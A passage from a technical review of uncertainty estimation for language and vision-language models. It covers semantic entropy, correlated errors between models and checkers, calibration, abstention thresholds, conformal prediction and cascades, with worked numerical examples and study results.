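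Semantic entropy also did better than 0.51 on post-trained vision-language models when tests covered all their answers, with an average AUROC of 0.715 on A-OKVQA in the study by Ta and colleagues and 0.773 on the image questions used by Lau and colleagues. These averages are compatible with near-chance performance on confident errors, which made up only 5% to 16% of the post-trained models' errors in the counts by Huang and colleagues. If a tenth of the errors had an AUROC of 0.5 against the right answers and the rest had 0.74, the overall AUROC would be about 0.72. Neither image study compared models before and after post-training, so we don't know whether post-training has the same effect on answers about images.

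### Can logits distinguish repeated errors from repeated truths?

The raw scores behind a model's token probabilities are called logits. Logits of 12 and 10 produce the same probabilities as logits of 4 and 2 (0.88 and 0.12) because the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits. In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) propose also using the overall level of the logits. Earlier research had found higher logits for inputs that resembled a model's training data, so a low level might indicate missing knowledge even when all the samples agree.

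The method samples *n* answers and groups them by meaning. For an answer in group *C*, the score is

$$U = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in C} \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} z_{i,t}$$

where $z_{i,t}$ is the logit of token *t* in answer *i*, and $T_i$ is the number of tokens in that answer. Suppose five answers all agree. If their average logit is 20, the score is −20. If it is 14, the score is −14, which means more uncertainty. Semantic entropy is zero in both cases. If only three of the five answers belong to the group and their average logit is 20, the score is −12, so it also takes agreement into account.

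Ma and colleagues tested two text models on English trivia and on CSQA, a set of questions in Chinese. These are the AUROCs:

| Model and dataset | Semantic entropy, all questions | Semantic Energy, all questions | Semantic Energy, only when all samples agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, CSQA | 0.716 | 0.761 | 0.667 |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.696 | 0.748 | 0.621 |
| ERNIE-21B, CSQA | 0.774 | 0.802 | 0.589 |
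| ERNIE-21B, TriviaQA | 0.751 | 0.810 | 0.658 |

When all the samples agree, semantic entropy always scores 0.5, so Semantic Energy adds information. But Semantic Energy still ranks 33% to 41% of the pairs in the wrong order.

Empirical results support using logits more strongly than theory does. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the training loss unchanged, so training doesn't directly determine their overall level. Any connection between that level and what the model has learned is empirical and may differ between models or between common and rare words.

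Ma and colleagues also compared their score only with semantic entropy. Token probabilities can differ between questions even when all the samples agree, so a simpler score based on them might have produced some of the same gain. When Huang and colleagues tested confident answers, the entropy of the model's token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.69 for Mistral-7B and 0.73 for Qwen3-8B. This entropy includes the small probability that a model gives to other answers, which ten samples will often miss.

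### When every answer is acceptable

Samples can also differ when none of them is wrong, as with "anagram" and "dyslexia", and their entropy may be higher than that of samples with errors. If a table holds a cup, a plate and a spoon, and a model asked to name any object on it gives each of the three answers equally often, the entropy is ln 3 = 1.099. The ten answers about Australia's capital had a lower entropy, 0.898, although four of them were wrong.

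On text questions, *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that every method gave higher uncertainty when a question had several valid answers, which made right answers harder to distinguish from wrong ones. But when a question was ambiguous, models often settled on one interpretation, and their uncertainty could be lower than it was for wrong answers.

*Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) proposes using the logical relations between answers that differ only in how specific they are, such as "in the 1920s" and "in the early 20th century", so that compatible answers don't count as conflicting.

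Another approach is to find out why the answers differ. In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025), a second language model read the sampled answers and judged whether the question was unclear or the first model lacked knowledge. Clarifying the questions it had labelled ambiguous greatly reduced the uncertainty, but clarification had little effect when the first model lacked knowledge. This is better evidence than a label alone because the researchers changed the supposed cause and measured the result.

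Staliūnaitė and colleagues gave an error predictor both the uncertainty score and information about ambiguity. Adding the ambiguity information improved its predictions for every model, dataset and score they tested, and the best version had an AUROC of 0.904 on TriviaQA. But some of their predictions need training questions that people have labelled for ambiguity, and all the tests used only text.

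Captions probably cause more false alarms than short answers because two accurate captions can mention different things, as two accurate biographies can. There is little direct evidence on how often this happens. The closest is from *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (2026), in which several vision-language models marked the hallucinated parts of other models' outputs. Disagreement among the models correlated with disagreement among human annotators, so some of the models' disagreement probably came from wording that was open to dispute.

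### What does a passed check add?

Checking an answer against the image can catch an error that every sample repeats, such as the answer "lung" for a brain scan. How much a pass should raise our confidence depends on how often the checker passes wrong answers. If *a* is the share of answers that are right, *r* the share of right answers that pass and *w* the share of wrong answers that pass, then

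$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{a\,r}{a\,r + (1-a)\,w}$$

Suppose 70% of a model's answers are right, and the checker passes 90% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. A pass then raises the probability that an answer is right from 70% to 0.63/(0.63 + 0.06) = 91%. If the checker shares many of the model's mistakes and passes 80% of the wrong answers, a pass raises that probability only to 0.63/(0.63 + 0.24) = 72%.

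Testing the checker on a general collection of false statements may not reveal this problem. The relevant rate is how often it passes the false answers that this particular model gives. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, provide a way to estimate the difference. If two models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the probability that both accept the same false claim is

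$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If each model accepts 20% of false claims and ρ is 0.3, the probability that both accept a given false claim is 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.16 = 0.088. The second model therefore accepts 0.088/0.2 = 44% of the false claims that the first accepts, more than twice its overall rate. The table applies this calculation to the example above.

| Correlation of errors | Wrong answers that pass | Right after a pass | Right after a rejection |
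|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 91% | 23% |
| 0.3 | 44% | 83% | 29% |
| 0.75 | 80% | 72% | 54% |

Even when the correlation is 0.75, a rejection lowers the probability that the answer is right by 16 points, while a pass raises it by only two. Adding a second checker may not help much either. If two checkers each pass 20% of wrong answers and err independently, an answer that passes both would have a 98% probability of being right. But if the second checker always agrees with the first, that probability stays at 91%.

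### How many mistakes do different models share?

Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge the same true and false statements. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.25, and both models accepted 13.3% of the false statements. In the worst case, 37% of the statements that both accepted were false. They note that errors may be more strongly correlated when one model judges another's output, so 0.3 could underestimate the correlation between a model and its checker.

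Choosing a checker from a different model family does not always make the two models less likely to accept the same false statement. In tests with classifiers trained on the models' internal states, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but reduced shared acceptance of false statements only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, shared acceptance rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Shared acceptance also depends on how often each model is wrong, so an inaccurate checker from another family can be worse than an accurate one from the same family.

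A consistency test can find some errors that two models share without using the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues give both models a pair of statements, exactly one of which is true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If both models accept both statements, they share an error. But if both accept the false statement and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and the test misses the error. The reversed questions in *FESTA* can miss errors for the same reason.

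Other studies measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a rate of about 60% on HELM, a collection of language-model tests, with higher rates for more accurate models. On a question with four options, two wrong answers chosen at random would match a third of the time. Pairs of models from the same company matched only about two percentage points more often than other pairs.

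The overlap was even greater in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but the correct answer often lost the vote.

Tan and colleagues found much less overlap. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error. The 9.6% is a share of all those questions, including ones Llama answered correctly, whereas the 60% and 87% count only cases where the compared models were wrong. Models also have more ways to be wrong on questions without answer options.

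In the same study, a checker's ability seemed to matter more than its family. A classifier trained on Qwen2.5-7B's internal states detected the model's consistent errors on science questions with an AUROC of 0.825. Adding the internal states of a 3-billion-parameter model raised this to 0.836 with another Qwen and 0.845 with a Llama. With models of 70 billion parameters or more, the figures were 0.869 for Qwen and 0.879 for Llama.

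### Answers that come from habit

Vision-language models may also agree because they have learned the same expectations about the world. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested five models on pictures of animals with an extra leg. The models counted the legs correctly only 2.12% of the time, and 94.14% of the wrong answers gave the animal's usual number. If five models report four legs on a five-legged dog, their agreement is evidence of what they have learned about dogs rather than what is in the picture.

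*Believing Is Seeing* (2026) examined conflicts between the image and the model's expectation in eleven open models. Whether a model followed the image depended on how clear the image was and how strong the expectation was. Blurring the image made models rely on it less. Degrading the object that contradicted the expectation could change the answer, but degrading an equally large area elsewhere did not.

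Methods that test an answer by blurring the image or adding noise can lead a model to agree on a false answer. Suppose an image shows five legs, and a model answers "five" in half its samples and "four" in the other half. Blurring the legs may change every answer to "four", which reduces the entropy to zero but makes the model less accurate. This may partly explain why Ta and colleagues found that noise barely improved error detection for Gemma3 on VILP, whose questions suggest wrong answers.

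It is harder to measure how often models answer from habit on ordinary questions. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), at least one of five models gave the right answer without the image on 46% of 4,751 questions. But many of these questions were yes/no or multiple-choice. If five models guessed at random, at least one would be right on 97% of yes/no questions, so the 46% is poor evidence of habit.

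*Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) provides evidence that models do use the image on other questions. Six open models answered 40% to 69% of its easiest questions correctly with the image, but only 5% to 9% without it. When the text reveals so little about the answer, two models that agree have probably both used the image, although they may have misread it in the same way. Asking both models again without the image can show whether habit could explain their agreement on a particular question. If they still give the same answer, their agreement is little evidence that either used the image.

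## How can a score decide when to answer, abstain or ask for help?

To use an entropy score, a developer has to estimate how often answers with that score are wrong and then decide how much risk to accept. For example, a hospital needs both the estimated error rate and a risk limit to decide whether to show a doctor an answer with an entropy of 0.9.

### From a score to a probability of error

The developer runs the model on labelled cases, meaning questions with known answers, and fits a curve that gives the error rate at each score. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two constants, *a* and *b*. For an entropy *H*,

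$$P(\text{error}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(aH + b)}}$$

Suppose the fit gives *a* = 2 and *b* = −2. An entropy of 0 then means a 12% chance of error, and the entropy of 0.898 from the example about Australia's capital means a 45% chance. The probability at zero entropy is above zero because in some of the labelled cases the model repeated the same error in every sample.

Isotonic regression fits a series of steps instead of the smooth curve used in Platt scaling. It is more flexible, but every score on the same step gets the same probability, so some of the ranking is lost. *Pinocchio* (2026), which estimates the confidence of language models from their text alone, fitted both methods to 100 labelled answers per model. Platt scaling left the AUROC unchanged, while isotonic regression created ties but cut the ECE from 0.096 to 0.063. On mathematics questions, *From token probabilities to calibrated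 confidence* (2026) found that 50 labelled examples already helped substantially.

Platt scaling preserves the ranking of answers by confidence when its fitted curve rises. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that this held for all 22 combinations of model and task tested. Platt scaling therefore makes no difference if a model always answers the 80% of questions with the highest confidence scores, but it matters when the threshold depends on the probability itself.

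### Setting the threshold

Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses λ points and silence earns nothing. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, giving it earns *p* − λ(1 − *p*) on average, which is at least zero when

$$p \ge \frac{\lambda}{1 + \lambda}$$

This is Chow's rule, from 1970. With λ = 1, the model should answer when *p* is at least 0.5, and with λ = 9, when *p* is at least 0.9. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) applies the rule to agents that answer clinical questions by querying a database. It calibrates *p* first, because the rule is optimal only for accurate probabilities. *Removable Defects* (2026) adds that operators must be able to adjust the threshold, since the right level depends on the stakes.

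Asking for help costs money, and the helper can also be wrong. If the model is wrong with probability *q* and the helper with probability *h*, asking saves money on average when (*q* − *h*) times the cost of an error exceeds the cost of asking. If an error costs €100, asking costs €10 and the helper is wrong 5% of the time, the system should ask for help whenever *q* is above 15%. The developer should measure *h* on the questions that the system passes to the helper, because those are probably harder than average.

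If a model gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, a threshold that flags 75% of the wrong answers and 15% of the right ones refers 150 + 120 = 270 questions to a helper. The system answers the other 730 and gets 50 of them (6.8%) wrong. If the helper gets 10% of the referred questions wrong, that adds 27 errors, for a total of 77.

The table compares this threshold with others on the same invented score, whose AUROC is about 0.85. The costs are in units of one referral, calculated as if the helper were always right.

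| Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Questions referred | Errors among answers given | Total cost if an error costs 5 | Total cost if an error costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 50% | 5% | 140 | 100 of 860 (11.6%) | 640 | 1,140 |
| 75% | 15% | 270 | 50 of 730 (6.8%) | 520 | 770 |
| 90% | 40% | 500 | 20 of 500 (4.0%) | 600 | 700 |
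| 100% | 100% | 1,000 | No answers given | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The 75% threshold is best when an error is as bad as five referrals, and the 90% threshold is best when an error is as bad as ten. AURAC averages over all thresholds, so it can't show which one to use.

### What rejection achieved on medical images

*Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy* (Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues, 2026) tested two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, on 706 questions about radiology images. Each model answered every question 15 times, and a filter rejected questions with a discrete semantic entropy above 0.3, calculated with base-10 logarithms (0.69 nats). This limit is fairly lenient, since a question passes even if nine answers share one meaning and six share another.

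GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 51.7% to 76.3%, but the filter rejected 53% of the questions. For GPT-4.1, the filter rejected 29%, and accuracy rose from 54.8% to about 68.3%. The published accuracy for GPT-4.1 after filtering is 63.8%, which conflicts with the reported gain of 13.5 points and with the separate results for the two datasets.

Much of this gain came from rejecting one type of question. In the larger dataset, a quarter of the 500 questions asked what abnormality the image showed, and GPT-4.1 got 12.8% of those right. Refusing all of them would have left 375 questions with an accuracy of 80.0%. The entropy filter left 373 with an accuracy of 76.1%, so a simple rule about question types would have worked better for this model. The filter let through 31 abnormality questions, of which GPT-4.1 answered three correctly. For GPT-4o, the filter reached 79.0% on 305 questions, compared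 with 74.1% on 375 under the simple rule.

Trials with text models have used signals that take less computation than entropy. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) cut the error rate from 7.3% to 2.6% by setting aside the 20% of answers with the lowest top probability. *Fail Fast, or Ask* (2025) asked for help on the questions that produced the longest reasoning. Doing this for 7.5% of questions cut Qwen3's error rate from 3% to 1%, but the same signal didn't help with OpenAI's o3.

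### Stated confidence, agreement and a mixture

*Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2026, *Journal of Medical Internet Research*) compared several kinds of confidence on the same cases. The study started with 330 quizzes from the Korean Society of Ultrasound in Medicine and kept the 94 that were multiple-choice. Four models answered each case 20 times at a temperature of 1 and stated a confidence each time.

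The hybrid score multiplies each option's share of the 20 answers by the average confidence stated for it, then takes the highest result. If a model picks A 12 times with an average confidence of 80% and B eight times with 90%, the options score 48 and 36, so the hybrid confidence is 48%. These are the AUROCs:

| Model | Stated confidence, first answer | Stated confidence, averaged | Agreement (entropy) | Hybrid |
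|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.532 | 0.661 | 0.779 | 0.826 |
| GPT-5 | 0.719 | 0.659 | 0.755 | 0.767 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.706 | 0.636 | 0.671 | 0.676 |
| GPT-4o | 0.597 | 0.592 | 0.576 | 0.629 |

The hybrid did best for three of the four models, but its lead over agreement was only 0.01 to 0.05, and the 95% intervals extend about 0.1 on either side of each figure. Han and colleagues also devised the hybrid after collecting the data, so it needs testing on new cases.

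The hybrid had the lowest ECE for GPT-5, at 0.098, compared with 0.140 for agreement and 0.176 for the first stated confidence. Part of this improvement may come from the fact that the models were overconfident and multiplying two numbers below one lowers the confidence. Applying Platt scaling to agreement alone might have reduced ECE as much.

The ECE is imprecise because it comes from only 94 cases split into ten bins. The quizzes are public, so the models may have seen them in training. Accuracy was similar on the 22 newest cases, but a sample that small could reveal only a large difference. Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of grouping free-text answers.

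The quiz site's users, mainly radiologists and trainees, had a median accuracy of 59% on these cases, while Gemini 3 Pro scored over 72%. Referring cases to a typical user would therefore help only if the score could be used to select those on which that user did better than Gemini.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers and guarantees how often such sets contain the right one. Suppose a model gives a probability to each of several diagnoses, and the developer has 99 labelled scans. For each scan, the developer computes one minus the probability the model gave the true diagnosis. If the 90th smallest result is 0.85, the set for a new scan includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.15. A scan with probabilities of 0.6 for pneumonia, 0.25 for oedema and 0.1 for a normal lung gets the set {pneumonia, oedema}.

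If the new scan comes from the same source as the old ones, its result is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore falls within the first 90 with a probability of 90%. In general,

$$P\bigl(Y \in C(X)\bigr) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

where *C*(*X*) is the set for input *X*, *Y* is the right answer and α is the accepted failure rate. The guarantee doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate. A poor model simply gets larger sets.

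The 90% target is an average over cases. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) describe a hypothetical skin clinic where 95% of patients are white and 5% are black. Sets that contain the right diagnosis for 92% of white patients and 62% of black patients still meet the target. In their test on skin images, the sets contained the right diagnosis more often than the target for common moles and less often for melanoma.

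A 90% conformal guarantee applies to the average over all sets, so sets with only one answer can be right less than 90% of the time. With two possible diagnoses, for example, a method could return both for 90% of patients and a single wrong diagnosis for the other 10%. It would meet the guarantee even though every single-diagnosis set was wrong. Mehrtens and colleagues therefore advise against using conformal sets to choose which answers to accept.

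### When the cases change

The guarantee no longer holds when new cases differ from the calibration cases. Mehrtens and colleagues trained a tumour detector on images from three clinics and tested it on images from two others. The sets missed their coverage target at the new clinics, but recalibrating with 1,000 labelled images from those clinics restored the target coverage. Changing only the proportion of images with tumours also broke the guarantee.

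Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, calibrated CLIP and two similar models on photographs and tested them on sketches. Average coverage fell from the 90% target to about 86%, but it was below 70% for 10% to 12% of the 1,000 classes and zero for the worst class. Nothing they measured on the photographs predicted well which classes would fail. Raising CLIP's target to 99.9% increased coverage for its worst class to only 31%, and the prediction sets contained an average of 453 labels.

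Ordinary thresholds have the same weakness. If the model's error rate in the earlier example doubles to 40% while the detection and false-alarm rates stay the same, the system answers 610 questions and gets 100 wrong, so the error rate among its answers rises from 6.8% to 16.4%.

### A limit on errors, and a second look

Open-ended answers don't come from a fixed list, so a developer may prefer to limit the error rate among the answers given. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) does this by choosing the loosest threshold at which an upper confidence bound on that rate stays below the limit. To show with 90% confidence that the error rate is below 5%, a developer who fixes one threshold in advance needs 45 accepted calibration answers with no errors. A developer who tries 17 thresholds and applies a standard correction for doing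 so needs about 100.

Such limits can force a system to reject most answers. In *Look Again Before You Abstain*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave LLaVA-1.5 photographs and claims that a particular object was present, half of which were false. They scored each claim by how much its probability fell when a black image replaced the photograph. Keeping errors below 5% meant accepting only 18% of the claims.

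Their alternative is to zoom in on parts of the image when a claim is borderline and keep the highest score. Zooming also raises the scores of some false claims, so reusing the old threshold broke the error limit in all 300 random splits of the data. After recalibration on the new scores, the method could accept 32% of claims under a guaranteed 10% error limit, compared with 23% without zooming. Under a 5% limit, it accepted only 6%, compared with 14% without zooming, because it had to correct for trying many more settings.

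The best second check depends on the claim. For claims that one object was left or right of another, the black-image score had an AUROC of 0.57, and mirroring the photograph raised it to 0.77. Turning photographs upside down to check "above" and "below" gave an AUROC of 0.50, probably because the model had rarely seen such images.

### Generative Score Inference

Ordinary conformal prediction applies one cutoff to every input. In *Generative Score Inference for Multimodal Data*, Tian and Shen (2026) try to estimate a separate cutoff for each input. They run a model on labelled cases and measure the distance between each output and its reference. They train a diffusion model to generate plausible distances for a given input. For a new input, they draw 1,000 distances and use the fraction that exceed a limit to estimate the probability that the output is unacceptable.

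Generative Score Inference aims for 90% coverage for each kind of input, not only on average. On a table of medical spending, ordinary conformal prediction covered 90% of cases overall but only 15% in the worst of ten subgroups. Generative Score Inference covered 91% overall and 80% in the worst subgroup. Its guarantee depends on its diffusion model having learned the true distribution of distances, which is hard to verify for an unusual input.

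For the multimodal test, Tian and Shen used captions that the model BLIP wrote for 10,000 photographs. They used 8,000 to train the diffusion model, 1,000 for calibration and 1,000 for testing. The task was to select well-captioned images while limiting the false discovery rate, the expected share of bad captions among those selected. The method found more of the well-captioned images than the earlier method Conformal Alignment, and the actual rate stayed close to the limit.

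However, a caption counted as good if its ROUGE-L word overlap with a human caption was above 0.3. This standard would accept a caption that named the wrong animal in the earlier cat-on-a-sofa example. The diffusion model also receives only the image's embedding, so it learns which images BLIP tends to caption well without checking the caption.

Generative Score Inference caught more hallucinations than semantic entropy at practical false-alarm rates on 293 text questions from WikiQA. Its test stage took 67 seconds, compared with four hours for semantic entropy, which needed ten answers per question. But it had learned from 1,040 answers with verified references, and Tian and Shen acknowledge that its reliability depends on having such data.

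### What each check costs and what it can catch

The time and money needed for sampling depend on how long the model reasons. In the ultrasound study, one answer took GPT-4o 6 seconds and GPT-5 71 seconds. Twenty answers in sequence took GPT-4o 2 minutes and GPT-5 29 minutes. About ten answers seemed to be enough. Generating them in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the cost.

Grouping the answers can cost more than producing them. In a preprint of the radiology trial, Wienholt and colleagues (2025) put GPT-4o's cost per question at $0.11 for sampling and $0.61 for comparing the 15 answers with one another. A small language-inference model would make the comparison cheaper, and Lau and colleagues' method, UMPIRE, takes almost no time after sampling.

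| Check | Main cost | Suited to catching | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Several answers, plus grouping | Arbitrary answers to questions the model can't answer | Errors repeated in every sample |
| Altered inputs | Several answers, with each altered image processed afresh | Confident readings of ambiguous images, and answers that don't depend on the image | Misreadings that survive the change |
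| A second model | One or more runs per answer or claim | Repeated errors that the image contradicts | Errors that both models make |

A system can combine these checks in a cascade, with cheap ones first. *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (2025) gives each model except the last two thresholds. Answers with high confidence go to the user, those with middling confidence go to a larger model, and the system declines the rest at once. It sets the thresholds to minimise

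$$P(\text{error in an answer given}) + \lambda_c\,\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}] + \lambda_a\,P(\text{abstention})$$

where the two constants express how much running costs and abstentions matter compared with errors.

A cascade that refers only uncertain answers to a second model never checks the consistent errors, because their entropy is low. In the example with 1,000 questions, the second model sees only the 270 referred questions, so it can't catch any of the 50 errors among the other 730. Suppose it checks those 730 answers instead and accepts 90% of the right ones and 44% of the wrong ones, as in the earlier example of a checker that shares some of the model's mistakes. It would catch 28 of the 50 errors and reject 68 right answers.

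If checking every confident answer costs too much, the operator can have a person check a random sample. This catches few errors, but it lets the operator estimate how many confident answers are wrong. The checked answers also provide new labelled cases for refitting the curve when the questions or images change.
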